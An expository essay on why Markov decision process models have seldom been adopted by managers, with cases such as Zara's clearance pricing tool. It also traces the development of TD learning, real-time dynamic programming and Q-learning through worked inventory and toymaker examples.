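In the early 1980s D. J. White, an operations researcher at Manchester University, began collecting MDP studies whose results had been put into practice or had at least influenced a decision. White (1985) reported in *Real Applications of Markov Decision Processes* that he had found few whose results had been put into practice, although researchers were trying to model more and more things as MDPs.

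White's 1988 sequel, *Further Real Applications of Markov Decision Processes*, also admitted studies that only analyzed real data, which is a much weaker test. Hall and Rust's study of the steel wholesaler would pass it because they used the firm's records, even though the firm never tried their rule. White's *A Survey of Applications of Markov Decision Processes* (1993) classified papers by their use of real-life data, their results about the structure of the best policy, and their special methods of computation. None of these categories shows whether a manager followed the policy.

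In his 2016 foreword to *Markov decision processes in practice*, Frederick Hillier, whose textbook gives MDPs a full chapter, wrote that he had "long been frustrated by the sparsity of publications" on their applications. He thought the shortage had been less severe when White was writing. The book's editors, Richard Boucherie and Nico van Dijk, agreed that practical development seemed to have stopped. They blamed difficult notation and concepts and a general belief that MDPs take too much computing, and they argued that faster computers and better approximations now justified a revival.

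One of their chapters develops a rule for dispatching ambulances in the Dutch region of Flevoland that reduces the share of late arrivals by 13 percent, compared with always sending the closest idle ambulance. Computing such a rule may not be the last obstacle to using it, because a dispatcher would sometimes have to explain to a family why the closest idle ambulance was not sent.

### Secrecy or absence

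After Howard gave his account of the Sears study in the 1970s, someone suggested that the lack of published applications was due more to secrecy than to journals being unwilling to publish them. Howard blamed both. He said that firms keep their best ideas to themselves, at least for a while, and give their analysts little reason to publish. He also said that most editors were academics who could neither appreciate nor evaluate an application. The only other significant use of MDPs that he knew of concerned metals futures, and it was secret too.

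Howard also gave a reason unrelated to secrecy. The people with suitable problems didn't know the models well enough to apply them, and the people who knew the models seldom met a practical problem. He said with regret that MDPs had become mainly the province of mathematicians.

Firms may be keeping applications secret, or the separation Howard described may be preventing them. The journals can't show which matters more, and they rarely cover policies that managers threw away, because few people write articles about them. Rust asked firms directly. Patrick Bajari, chief economist at Amazon, replied that he couldn't discuss the company's intellectual property. Benjamin Golub, chief risk officer at the investment firm BlackRock, knew of no uses of dynamic programming on his side of the business. Bajari's reply is consistent with secrecy and Golub's with a lack of applications, but Rust did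 not survey firms systematically.

In his 2002 afterword, Howard thought that a lack of data no longer kept firms from using MDPs. Stores and websites now recorded what customers bought, so firms could apply MDPs "to a wide variety of problems on a routine basis". If missing data had been the main obstacle, confirmed uses should have become common by 2018, but Rust still had trouble finding any that year. Either firms were keeping many uses secret or something else was holding managers back.

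### The practicality gap

Howard had already proposed an explanation in 1968, in a letter to the journal *Management Science* titled *The Practicality Gap*. He compared the editors' topic, the interface between management science and managers, to an interface between physics and the motorist, or between aeronautical science and the airline pilot. He wrote that the gap in those cases is so wide that "we almost need a whole new profession to fill it", and he thought the same of management.

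The phrase caught on. *Problems in the Utilization of Management Science/Operations Research*, an article from the early 1970s, describes a decade of "proverbial lore" about the gap. It also describes the position of a manager who hears that her methods are out of date and that knowledge she doesn't have points to a better way.

John Little, who built marketing models at MIT, began a 1970 paper with "The big problem with management science models is that managers practically never use them." Little (2004), in *Comments on “Models and Managers”*, recalled the obstacles he had seen. Many models left out the things a manager could control. Data were poor, and modelers often dropped an important part of a problem because they couldn't measure it. Managers rejected models they didn't understand and went back to thinking about one variable at a time.

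Little wanted models that were simple and covered the important issues, even if the manager had to supply some numbers from her own judgment. Those numbers may be wrong, however. In two field experiments with comparison groups and one laboratory study, people made better decisions with such models. In two sets of laboratory experiments by other researchers, people with a model based on judgment made worse decisions on average than people without one.

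Marshall Fisher, who had built models for logistics firms and retailers, told Little that a model can either run without human intervention or support a manager who stays in charge. A model of the first kind might plan delivery routes overnight or set reorder points for millions of store-product combinations. It has to be accurate and needs a powerful solver, but after a period of checking, nobody has to understand each answer. For models that support a manager, Fisher found that "simplicity and transparency beats complex optimization every time". Most of his failures came from giving managers sophisticated models whose workings they couldn't see.

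An MDP can serve either purpose, since its best policy may be a rule with two marks or a table with 50,000 lines.

Little also found that many managers were using models without knowing it. Companies that sell supermarket data build assumptions about promotions and prices into their figures, and managers call the results "data". The models do get used this way, but managers can't object to assumptions they don't know about.

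### Advice for a manager with unclear aims

Rust considered three reasons why so few firms use dynamic programming. Managers may already make nearly optimal decisions from experience, they may not know how to set up and solve their problems, or the problems may be too complex for anyone to solve. He thought the last two were more likely. He added that many firms don't have a clear objective to maximize. Economists usually assume that a firm maximizes the present value of its dividends, but an owner who lives on those dividends may prefer a steady income to a larger, erratic one.

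American football shows how an unclear objective complicates the advice. On fourth down, a team can kick or use its last play to try to gain the remaining yards, and it loses the ball if the try fails. Rust describes a study in which the economist David Romer used dynamic programming to find which choice gives the better chance of winning. Teams kicked much more often than the calculation recommended. Romer suggested that fans might dislike a failed gamble more than they enjoy a successful one, in which case a cautious coach may be serving his employer well.

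According to Rust, teams have since become bolder. Doug Pederson, the coach of the Philadelphia Eagles, defended one such gamble to the press by saying it had raised the chance of winning by 0.5 percent. That is at most one extra win in 200 such decisions, far too small a gain for a coach to confirm the advice from his own games.

Rust's best example of a successful application also depended on executives rejecting part of what was recommended. A contact lens company paid its 87 sales agents a salary plus commission, with a quarterly quota and a ceiling. Misra and Nair found that agents sold less when they were far from the quota or had already met it. They modeled each agent as planning his effort over time and calculated the most profitable pay plan for each. The company worried that separate plans would damage morale and lead to charges of discrimination, neither of which the model included.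 In January 2009 it adopted a single plan for everyone, without quotas or ceilings. Revenue rose by about $12 million a year, or 9 percent.

The figure comes from comparing one period with another, so other changes could have contributed. Rust thinks it is probably too low, because the new plan began during a deep recession. The company's objection was reasonable, but nobody measured what the separate plans would have earned or how much resentment they would have caused.

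Rust thinks, from his own experience, that a manager would gladly adopt a program that increased profits, provided it was cheap, avoided large risks, left most of the business alone and didn't require a strategy that was hard to explain to shareholders. The last condition can rule out good advice. McClelland and Rust calculated that firms renting out construction machines could earn 10 to 25 percent more by replacing the machines during recessions, when replacement is relatively cheap. But a manager who did that would have to ask her board for money just as competitors were cutting back.

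Sellers of planning software may not know whether customers follow its advice. The economist Laurence Kotlikoff founded a company that sells MaxFi, a financial planning program that uses dynamic programming. MaxFi had more than 100,000 customers at $99 a year, but he told Rust that he had no direct information on how many followed its recommendations. The program also didn't yet treat the future as fully random, so it solved a simpler problem than an MDP.

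### When to depart from the table

An analyst can use the scores from Howard's improvement step to tell the manager what it costs to depart from the policy once and then return to it. For the shop with room for two units, the table would look like this:

| Units left | Recommended action | Alternative | Extra cost of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | order two | order one | 2.60 |
| none | order two | order nothing | 4.70 |
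| one | order nothing | order one | 1.40 |

If one unit is left and the manager has a hunch that two customers are coming, she can compare it with the 1.40. Let $q$ be the chance that two customers come this week, and suppose that the remaining weeks divide between no customers and one in the usual proportions. A second unit then saves

$$0.8+7.2\,q$$

in expected costs, now and later. A delivery costs 4, so she should order if $q$ is above $4/9$, or about 44 percent. In an ordinary week it is 25 percent.

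Suppose she acts on such a hunch about five times a year. If two customers turn up 60 percent of the time, each override saves 1.12, and the shop's annual cost of about 172 falls by 3 percent. If her hunches are worthless, each override costs 1.40, and the annual cost rises by 4 percent.

Finding out which is true would take a long time. After four years she would have made 20 overrides, and an observed success rate of 60 percent would have a standard error of 11 percentage points. A chain of a hundred such shops would collect 500 cases in a year, enough to judge its managers as a group but hardly any of them individually.

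A manager may also override the policy because her incentives differ from the firm's. If head office blames her for lost sales but pays for deliveries out of another budget, she will want to top up every week, which costs the firm 21 percent more. In other cases the model is wrong. If changing a price means relabeling the shelves, she will ignore small recommended changes, and she may be right to do so if the analyst left that work out of the reward. An adviser who expects this may be tempted to recommend larger changes than are best, to get her to act.

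### What managers did with recommendations

According to *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020), most firms let managers override their tools because managers may know things that the tools don't. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* summarizes research based on a large retailer's records, which suggests that managers can improve forecasts by overriding the model selectively when there is little historical data or the environment is very uncertain. They can make forecasts worse when they are under pressure from others or have the wrong incentives. This research concerns forecasts rather than decisions, but the two kinds of override resemble the useful hunch and the needless delivery in the shop.

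With plenty of data, a central program may do better than people in the field. In a summary of research on prices set locally by a sales force, Columbia Business School reports that centrally optimized prices for each market could have raised the firm's profits by up to 27 percent. The researchers used only the information the firm had when it set its list prices. As with the steel wholesaler, the gain is a calculation, since the prices were never offered to customers, and 27 percent is the top of the range.

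Zara, the Spanish clothing chain, gave its managers a tool for pricing clearance sales. When a store marks down a coat, it sells some stock now that it could have sold later at another price, so the choice resembles an MDP. Until 2007, Zara chose its markdowns informally and by hand. In *Clearance Pricing Optimization for a Fast-Fashion Retailer*, Caro and Gallien (2011) describe how they worked with the company's pricing team on a replacement, which feeds a sales forecast into a program that optimizes prices. They tested it in a controlled field experiment in every Belgian and Irish store during the fall and winter season of 2008.

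At first, managers followed few of the recommendations. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, studied their decisions over seven clearance campaigns, during which Zara twice changed what the tool displayed. It first added a measure of revenue, which made no significant difference. It then added a reference point showing whether the figure was good or bad. After that, managers followed more of the recommendations and were less likely to cut a price the tool had advised them to keep. They were also more willing to follow a recommendation that matched the rule of thumb they had used before.

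The optimization had not changed much. According to UCLA Anderson Review, adherence rose because of small changes in the information on the screen. That supports Little's view that managers need to understand what a model is for, and it is a reason to show the shop's manager the cost of each alternative along with the recommended order. But following more recommendations is an improvement only if they are good, and a clear display might also persuade a manager to follow a bad one.

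Comparing the weeks when a manager overrides the policy with the weeks when she follows it can't show whether her overrides help, because managers tend to override in unusual situations. A shop that loses money in the weeks she overrides the policy might have lost more by following it. In a fair test, she would write down the order she wants each week, and then a coin toss would decide whether the shop uses her order or the policy's. Over many weeks, the difference in average cost would show how much money her judgment saves or loses compared with the policy.

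Such a test could still miss the rare case in which a refusal matters most. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention programs that set prices automatically by tracking competitors, one of which priced a textbook at $23 million. Another error put thousands of products on sale for a penny and cost small vendors up to £100,000. Any employee who saw those prices could have stopped them. Even if the shop manager's worthless hunches cost 7 a year, she would be worth keeping in charge if, once every ten years, she prevented an error that would have cost 100.

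A manager has to notice an error before she can stop it, and that becomes harder as the program takes over more of the work. At the online clothing retailer Zalando, according to Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, algorithms price the vast majority of products, while managers monitor the prices and can override them. The program's price takes effect unless a manager steps in, whereas the Sears table had no effect until somebody pulled the address plates.

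## Replacing the solved model with a program that learns while acting

A program that sets prices by itself, as Zalando's algorithms do, could also use what customers do next to improve its policy. Howard's solver could not, because it stopped once it had computed a table. Between the late 1950s and the mid-1990s, researchers worked out how a program could do each step of the analyst's calculation while the operation was running, using one observed transition at a time. The computer scientists Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton did much of this work. *Dynamic Programming*, a chapter of their textbook, presents the learning methods as attempts to get much the same result as Bellman's and Howard's methods with less computation and without a perfect model.

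Policy iteration shows what there was to replace. With a discount factor, Howard's evaluation step finds the value of the current policy $\pi$ by solving one equation for each state:

$$V(x)=r(x,\pi(x))+\beta\sum_y p(y\mid x,\pi(x))\,V(y)$$

At a discount factor of 0.9, the toymaker's policy of never spending is worth 15.49 from a successful toy and 5.60 from an unsuccessful one. The improvement step finds that advertising a successful toy once and then returning to that policy is worth 16.16, and that researching once after an unsuccessful toy is worth 6.27. He should therefore switch to both, which is the best policy. Evaluating the policy and improving it both use the rewards and transition probabilities of every state.

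### Estimating a policy's value from experience

Suppose the toymaker follows a fixed policy and a program only keeps score. After each period it has the old state $x$, the reward $r$ and the new state $y$. Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, adjusts its estimate for the old state like this:

$$V(x)\leftarrow V(x)+\alpha\,\big[\,r+\beta V(y)-V(x)\,\big]$$

The step size $\alpha$ is a number between zero and one. The term in brackets is the difference between the program's prediction before the period and its updated prediction after seeing the reward and the next state.

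Barto, Sutton and Watkins, in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*, derive this rule from the evaluation equation. When an estimate doesn't satisfy the equation, its error is the right-hand side minus the left. A program without a model can't compute the right-hand side, so it acts in the real system and uses the reward it received in place of the expected reward, and the value of the state it reached in place of the average over all the states it might have reached.

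The substitution works because the errors cancel on average. If the toymaker never spends, a successful toy earns 6 and stays successful half the time. If the program's estimates are already correct, it compares its estimate of 15.49 with either $6+0.9\times 15.49=19.95$ or $6+0.9\times 5.60=11.04$, which average 15.49. With a step size of 0.1, each period still moves the estimate up or down by about 0.45, so it keeps fluctuating around the correct value unless the step size shrinks.

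Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, argued that correcting a guess with a later guess usually works better than waiting for the final outcome. Suppose a player reaches a board position she has never seen, which leads to one she knows loses nine games in ten, but this time she wins. A method that learns only from final results would rate the new position as a winner, whereas temporal-difference (TD) learning would rate it as bad because it leads to a bad position. In Sutton's experiments, a program had to predict at which end a random walker would leave a short row of positions. The method that used only final outcomes gave the worst estimates.

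TD learning also needs less memory and arithmetic. An analyst who estimates a policy's transition probabilities from records keeps a count for every pair of states, which is 2,500 numbers for Howard's 50 Sears states. The analyst also has to solve the equations again whenever new records come in. TD learning keeps 50 numbers and changes one of them at a time. Yet Sutton proved that the simplest TD method, run repeatedly over a fixed set of records with small enough steps, arrives at the values the analyst would get by treating the observed frequencies as the true probabilities.

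His result for fresh data was weaker. It covered processes that eventually end and showed only that the average of the estimates approaches the true values. It was still the first proof that any TD method converges to correct predictions.

TD learning replaces only the evaluation step. The toymaker's program would learn the value of a successful toy, but it would still need the chance of success under each action to compare advertising with doing nothing.

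### Updating only the present state

Value iteration recalculates the value of every state in every round. A programmer can instead keep a single table and overwrite each value as soon as she has a new one, which usually speeds up convergence. She can also choose the order of the updates fairly freely. Dimitri Bertsekas showed in the 1980s that computers working at different speeds on different states still reach the right values, provided that none stops updating its states.

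Barto, Steven Bradtke and Satinder Singh used this freedom in *Learning to act using real-time dynamic-programming* (1995). Their method, real-time dynamic programming, updates only the state the system is in now:

$$V(x_t)\leftarrow\max_{a}\Big[\,r(x_t,a)+\beta\sum_y p(y\mid x_t,a)\,V(y)\Big]$$

All other values stay as they were. The program takes the action that reached the maximum, waits for the next state and repeats the calculation there. Suppose the toymaker's program starts with both values at zero, and his toy succeeds for two periods, fails and then succeeds again:

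| Period | Toy | Score for doing nothing | Score for spending | Action | New value of this state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | successful | 6.00 | 4.00 | do nothing | 6.00 |
| 2 | successful | 8.70 | 8.32 | do nothing | 8.70 |
| 3 | unsuccessful | 0.13 | 0.48 | research | 0.48 |
| 4 | successful | 10.13 | 10.35 | advertise | 10.35 |

The program's only mistake while learning is failing to advertise in the first two periods. From the third period on, it takes the best actions, though its values are still far below 22.20 and 12.31.

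For a large problem, this could avoid an enormous amount of computation. A warehouse with $10^{20}$ possible states will pass through very few of them in a lifetime, and the program does no work on the rest. But the convergence theorem assumes that the program updates every state infinitely often, and Rust points out that this is hard to ensure when some states come up rarely. Barto, Bradtke and Singh considered restarting the process repeatedly from every state. Nobody can do that with a working warehouse, so those extra trials have to be simulated, and the method is then no longer real-time.

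Real-time dynamic programming also needs the whole model. Its formula sums over the transition probabilities, so a person has to supply the same kind of numbers that Howard took from the Sears address plates.

### Doing without the transition probabilities

Christopher Watkins found a way around this in his Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989). His method, Q-learning, stores a value for each pair of state and action, where TD learning stores one for each state. The action value $Q(x,a)$ is the expected discounted total from taking action $a$ in state $x$ and following the best policy afterwards. For the toymaker there are four:

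| Toy | Do nothing | Spend |
|---|---|---|
| successful | 21.53 | 22.20 (advertise) |
| unsuccessful | 11.64 | 12.31 (research) |

Taking the larger number in each row of this table gives the best policy, so the improvement step is now a lookup that needs no probabilities.

The program learns the table by a rule much like TD learning's. After taking action $a$ in state $x$, receiving $r$ and arriving in $y$, it sets

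$$Q(x,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(x,a)+\alpha\,\big[\,r+\beta\max_b Q(y,b)\,\big]$$

and leaves every other entry alone. The maximum is taken over the actions $b$ available in the new state.

Suppose that partway through learning, the program's table gives a successful toy 21 for doing nothing and 20 for advertising. The program advertises a successful toy and earns 4, and the toy stays successful. The best entry for a successful toy is 21, so with a discount factor of 0.9, this step gives a new estimate for advertising of $4+0.9\times 21=22.9$. With a step size of 0.1, the entry for advertising becomes $0.9\times 20+0.1\times 22.9=20.29$.

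If the toy had failed instead, the evidence would have been worth $4+0.9\times 12=14.8$, and the entry would have dropped to 19.48. The toy succeeds four times as often as it fails, so advertising should gradually overtake doing nothing. The program never stores the probability 0.8, which affects the table only through how often each outcome occurs.

Control engineers had already built systems that adapt to unknown conditions. Sutton et al. (1991) observed that almost all of these systems were indirect, meaning that at each step they estimated a model from the data so far and recalculated the controls from it. Q-learning is direct, because it estimates the value of each action without estimating a model first.

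### When Q-learning finds the best policy

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to the true action values with probability 1 in any finite MDP with a discount factor below one, on these conditions:

- The rewards are bounded.
- The program tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each pair of state and action, the step sizes add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number.
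- The program keeps a separate table entry for each pair.

The condition on step sizes rules out steps that stay too large and steps that shrink too fast. If the step size is always 0.1, the sum of its squares is infinite, and random variation in each new trial keeps moving the estimate. If the step size on the $n$th trial is $1/(n+1)^2$, the sum of the steps is finite, and the initial guess keeps half its weight forever. A step size of $1/(n+1)$ meets the condition, so the weight of the initial guess falls to zero and the random fluctuations die out.

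Their proof turns the program's experience into a card game. Each card records one step: the state, the action, the reward, the next state and the step size. The bottom card holds the initial guesses. To play an action in a state, the player goes down the deck to the most recent card with that state and action. She then tosses a coin that comes up heads with a probability equal to the step size on the card. On heads, she collects the reward, moves to the next state and continues with only the cards below that one. On tails, she goes further down to look for an older card with the same state and action. If she reaches the bottom, she collects the initial guess and the game ends.

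Watkins and Dayan showed that the Q-learning table always contains the exact values of optimal play in this game. In the toymaker's update, the coin lands heads with probability 0.1. Heads gives the newest card's value, 22.9, and tails gives the older cards' value, 20, so the expected value is 20.29. As the deck grows, the odds and rewards in the game approach those of the real process, so the values in the table approach the real ones.

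Watkins and Dayan noted that no method could guarantee the best policy unless the program tried everything infinitely often. Even after a thousand tries, an action may look worse than it is because its results were unlucky.

The last condition excludes the problems for which people most want a learning program. A warehouse with $10^{20}$ states has too many for a table, so the program has to estimate values with a formula that covers many states at once, such as a neural network. Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may then fail to converge correctly, and Bradtke noted in the early 1990s that the few existing proofs covered only finite systems with tables or linear formulas. According to Rust, Howard's and Bellman's methods are generally faster and far more accurate than the learning methods on small problems with a known model. The learning methods become competitive on problems too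 large for the older methods, where the convergence guarantees no longer apply.

### From Witten's controller to Watkins's thesis

Programs that learn while controlling a Markov process are older than these proofs. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program adjusted its rating of one position toward its rating of the next. This is a TD method, and the earliest that Sutton knew of. Riordon (1967) derived a strategy for controlling Markov processes during operation when their dynamics are initially unknown.

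In 1977 Ian Witten published an adaptive controller for discrete-time Markov environments. It used a TD method to learn to predict discounted costs in an MDP, combining learning with Bellman's framework twelve years before Watkins. Witten also sketched a proof that it converges, but Sutton wrote in 1988 that the sketch left out many steps and that the theorem appeared to be false. Also in 1977, Paul Werbos proposed using such methods as an approximate form of dynamic programming.

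Barto and Sutton came to the subject through models of learning in animals and neurons. *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983) describes a program that learns to balance a pole hinged to a cart by pushing the cart left or right. Its only feedback was a failure signal when the pole tipped too far or the cart hit the end of the track. A failure may result from a push made many steps earlier, so it is hard to tell from the signal alone which push caused it.

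The program had two parts. One, the critic, used a TD method to learn to predict failure from each state, so the program could learn between falls. The other chose the pushes and adjusted its choices using the critic's current estimates. Together they performed Howard's two steps, evaluation and improvement, at the same time instead of in turn, though Barto and his colleagues didn't describe the program that way in 1983.

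Watkins connected learning while acting to MDPs. He recalls in *Turing Award 2025*, a page congratulating Barto and Sutton on their prize, that he met Sutton at a workshop in California in 1987, after leaving Cambridge without a doctorate and joining Philips Research Labs. Sutton gave him a copy of the 1983 paper, and he read it repeatedly on the flight home. The algorithm seemed unrelated to any theory he knew. In the company library he found a 1962 book by Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus that explained MDPs. Bellman and Dreyfus assumed that the whole model was known. Watkins instead imagined a small animal living inside the model, without knowing its structure and seeing only one state at a time. He decided that its learning would amount to dynamic programming done in small increments.

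Barto was visiting Cambridge in the spring of 1989, read an early draft of Watkins's thesis, and became his examiner. Watkins submitted the thesis that May. Before the end of the year, he, Barto and Sutton had written two papers explaining TD learning and the pole-balancer in terms of MDPs. Peter Dayan, a graduate student at Edinburgh, then pointed out that the thesis's sketch of a proof did not establish convergence with probability 1, and his 1992 paper with Watkins supplied a proof that did. Real-time dynamic programming, which unlike Watkins's method needs a model, followed in 1995.

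### What a person still supplies

| Method | What changes after each step | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy iteration | nothing, since it has already finished | all rewards and transition probabilities |
| TD learning | the value of the state just left | a policy to evaluate, and step sizes |
| Real-time dynamic programming | the value of the present state | all rewards and transition probabilities |
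| Q-learning | the value of the action just taken | step sizes and a rule for trying other actions |

All four also require someone to define the states and actions, set the discount factor and decide what counts as reward. With Q-learning, the analyst doesn't have to list the rewards in advance, but she does have to arrange for the program to receive one at each step. If she leaves the toymaker's evenings and weekends out of the model, Howard's method will find a policy that doesn't account for them, and Q-learning will do the same if she leaves them out of the reward signal.

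The definition of the states is just as important. The analyst who didn't separate new flops from old ones could have found his mistake by splitting the records. A Q-learning program with two states averages the two kinds of flop together, and its table doesn't show the difference. The convergence theorem doesn't help, because it assumes the state already contains everything that affects what happens next.

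### The price of exploring

Q-learning's guarantee depends on the program continuing to take actions that look worse. Suppose a few unlucky results have left the program with a value of 15 for advertising a successful toy. If it always takes the action with the highest value, it does nothing while the toy succeeds and does research when it fails. That policy is worth 18.05 from a successful toy, which is more than 15, so the program never tries advertising again and never corrects the value. The toymaker averages 1.42 a period instead of 2. If the program overrates advertising instead, it will advertise, and the results will lower its estimate.

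A common remedy is to have the program choose at random in a small share of periods. If it does so one time in ten and has two actions, half of its random choices will happen to be the better one, so it takes the worse action in 5 percent of periods. The toy is then successful in 137 periods out of 180. Average earnings in those periods fall from 4 to 3.9 or rise to 4.1, depending on which way the worse action moves them; here doing nothing is the worse action and earns more at once, so they rise to 4.1, and the average loss on an unsuccessful toy shrinks to 4.9. The long-run average is

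$$\tfrac{137}{180}\times 4.1-\tfrac{43}{180}\times 4.9=1.95$$

compared with 2.00 for a toymaker who never experiments. Exploring raises his income in the periods when it happens and costs him more than that later, through extra flops. Howard's scores give the same answer directly. In either state, the worse action scored 1 less than the better one, and 5 percent of 1 is 0.05.

That is a modest loss, but the program gathers information slowly. Once it favors research, it leaves a flop alone only about once in 84 periods. Collecting 20 such cases takes about 1,700 periods, or 32 years if a period is a week.

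The program can explore less as it learns. Rust describes adding random amounts to the action values before comparing them, and shrinking those amounts over time. If the program takes the worse action with probability $1/t$ in period $t$, the expected loss per period from exploring falls to zero, and the program still tries everything infinitely often, as the theorem requires. But it would take the worse action only about 14 times in the first million periods, so a program can satisfy the theorem and still learn too slowly to be useful in practice.

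Another trick is to start with values that are too high, so that each action looks better than it is until the program has tried it often. Watkins warns that this makes a program "pathologically exploratory", which does no harm in a small problem but wastes much time in a large one. He illustrates the difficulty with a program that looks for a target in a grid of 250,000 cells and chooses its actions at random a tenth of the time. Halfway through learning, the values have spread back from the target only slowly and unevenly, and the program habitually follows paths that are not the best. Watkins concludes that reinforcement learning is only half an algorithm, and that the other half is the control of exploration.

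### Where the mistakes happen

A learning program's data depend on its own choices, whereas Howard's came from mailings that Sears had already made. Two copies of the same program in the same business can end up with different records, and so different policies, because one had bad luck with advertising early on. The manager who replaces every worn machine similarly never learns how it would have performed if she had kept it, but she can ask a colleague who keeps worn machines longer.

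A program that learns while it is in use also makes its mistakes while it is in use. The staff at Sears could have caught a mistake in Howard's table before they mailed anything. When a Q-learning program tries a bad action, the customer has already received the catalog or seen the price.

For this reason, people usually train learning programs in a simulator, where mistakes waste only computing time. But a simulator has to produce the next state and the reward, so whoever builds it needs much of the knowledge that Q-learning was supposed to make unnecessary. Rust calls this a catch-22, because nobody can build a realistic simulator of a problem whose structure is unknown. Board games are an exception because their rules are a complete simulator, apart from the opponent's moves.

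In 1990 Sutton proposed a middle course called Dyna. The program learns a model from its own experience while it acts, and uses the model to practice between real steps. It learns more from each observation this way, but it also has the analyst's old problem, because its model is unreliable in states it has seldom visited. Watkins and Dayan similarly note that a Q-learning program that replays the same records endlessly finds the best policy for that sample of experience, which may differ from the best policy for the real process.

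A program trained in a simulator built from the toymaker's short record of research projects would do research after every flop, as Howard's solver recommended. If the true success rate is 0.5 instead of the estimated 0.7, that policy is a mistake, and a program that stops learning when it leaves the simulator will keep making it. A program that keeps updating its table in the real business will lower its value for research as projects fail more often than estimated, until doing nothing looks better. The toymaker pays for the failed projects in the meantime.

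## What changed when the solver was called an agent

The toymaker's Q-learning program does the analyst's calculation and also runs the business. Reinforcement learning calls whatever does both an "agent". Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, explains this usage to economists, for whom an agent is a person, a firm or a social planner whose choices they study. In reinforcement learning, the agent is a learning algorithm that someone deploys on behalf of a human decision-maker. The human, if there is one, is part of the environment and supplies the rewards.

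In the new vocabulary, the client for whom Howard computed his table is therefore outside the agent, along with the customers and the supplier. The example of the shop with room for two units shows how much else changes as a result.

### One shop, three arrangements

The shop's best policy is to order two units when the shelf is empty and otherwise to order nothing. Suppose the manager gives this policy as a table to a clerk, who checks the shelf every Monday, looks up the action and phones the supplier. The manager could instead load the table into the shop's computer, which would read the stock level and send the order itself. Or the manager could have the computer run Q-learning, so that it places orders from the start and updates its action values every week. Removing the clerk and letting the program learn often happen together, but the computer with a fixed table makes only the first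 change.

| Question | Clerk with the table | Computer with the same table | Learning program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | the manager adopts the table and the clerk applies it | the manager, once | the program, among the orders she permits |
| Where is the model? | in the analyst's files | in the analyst's files | nowhere, unless the program trains in a simulator |
| When does the optimizing happen? | before the first order | before the first order | after every week |
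| What does the reward stand for? | the analyst's estimate of the shop's costs | the analyst's estimate of the shop's costs | whatever number reaches the program each week |
| Who bears the errors? | the shop and its customers | the shop and its customers | the same people, who also pay for the program's experiments |
| Who can refuse? | the clerk or the manager, before each order | the manager, if she is watching | the manager, if she is watching, but a refusal can change what the program learns |

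The analyst's files contain the chances of zero, one or two customers, so anyone can ask whether a quarter of weeks really bring no customers. The learning program stores six action values, each of which combines demand, the delivery charge and all later costs in one number, so a manager who distrusts a value can't tell which part is wrong. Rawat points out that a program can be "model-free" in this sense even if it trains in a simulator that contains a complete model, because the program receives only the simulator's outputs. In that case, whoever runs the simulator still has the demand probabilities.

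Rawat also divides a reinforcement learning system's work into training, when the program changes its own numbers, and execution, when the policy is frozen. During execution, the agent has the same answers as the computer with the fixed table. "Online" training means only that the program generates fresh experience, usually in a simulator. The ride-hailing company DiDi learned values from past trips and then built them into its dispatch system, whereas a hotel's revenue management program kept updating its action values during live operation. Rust warns against making too much of the difference between offline and online methods, because an analyst who regularly collects new data and recomputes the table is adapting too.

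The reward is easy to get wrong in a running system. The clerk's table includes a cost for each lost sale, but the learning program receives that cost only if someone reports the customers who leave empty-handed. Without those reports, it would learn never to order anything, because the model counts lost sales as costs and leaves out income from sales.

All three arrangements can lose money through a bad estimate, but only the learning program places orders that it currently rates as worse than others. If it chooses at random among the possible orders in one week out of ten, the average weekly cost rises from 3.30 to 3.44, or about 7 a year. The increase is small, but customers also lose out, because in one of every 30 weeks that begin with an empty shelf the program orders nothing and turns everyone away.

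Refusals also affect a learning program differently than they affect the clerk. Suppose the manager dislikes tying up cash and cancels two out of three orders for two units, but lets single-unit orders through. With the clerk, the table stays the same, and the analyst may hear about the disagreement. A learning program that records only what it requested can't distinguish a canceled order from a supplier who fails to deliver. With such a supplier, the cheapest policy is to order one unit whenever fewer than two are on the shelf, which costs about 5.13 a week, compared with 5.33 for the best policy that still orders two. Over time, the program stops ordering two units. If the manager was wrong to refuse, the learned policy repeats her mistake and costs the shop 1.83 a week more than the original table. A designer can prevent this by recording each canceled order as "order nothing", because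 Q-learning can learn from actions that someone else chose.

### A learning system that wants something

The new vocabulary came partly from a theory of the brain. In the 1970s A. Harry Klopf, a US Air Force researcher, argued that nerve cells and whole animals seek to maximize a condition, much as a person seeks pleasure. Most theories of the time held that they keep conditions such as temperature in balance. Sutton and Barto began working together on a project to examine Klopf's ideas. In the preface to their textbook, they credit him with the idea of a learning system that wants something and adapts its behavior to get more of a special signal.

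An operations researcher would have said that the toymaker wanted a profit and the solver computed how to get it. In Klopf's picture, the learning system itself has the wants. The pole-balancing program of 1983 fits that description better than the Sears table does, because nobody asked the program about its aims and no client was waiting to apply its advice.

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues take some of the psychology back out of the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. Psychologists distinguish rewards, which are objects or events that an animal comes back for, from the reward signals that neurons produce. Singh, Lewis and colleagues write that what reinforcement learning calls rewards "would better be called reward signals". The theory works the same way whatever the signals come from or mean. Saying that a program "wants" sales is shorthand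 for saying that it gains a point for each sale and has to maximize its points.

### Where the agent stops

Sutton and Barto's rule is that anything the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 2D Physics-Based Object Manipulation in Clutter* (2023) restates the rule and adds that the boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge. Even if a program had a perfect model of the shop's supplier, the supplier would still be part of the environment.

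The reward calculation also belongs to the environment, even if it runs on the same computer as the program, because a program that could set its own reward at will would have no task. By the same rule, the reinforcement learning agent in an animal is only part of the animal. Singh and colleagues redraw the standard diagram to divide the environment into an internal part, which contains the systems that produce reward signals, and an external part. They also relabel the agent's output as decisions, because muscles, which belong to the internal environment, turn a decision to move into an action on the world.

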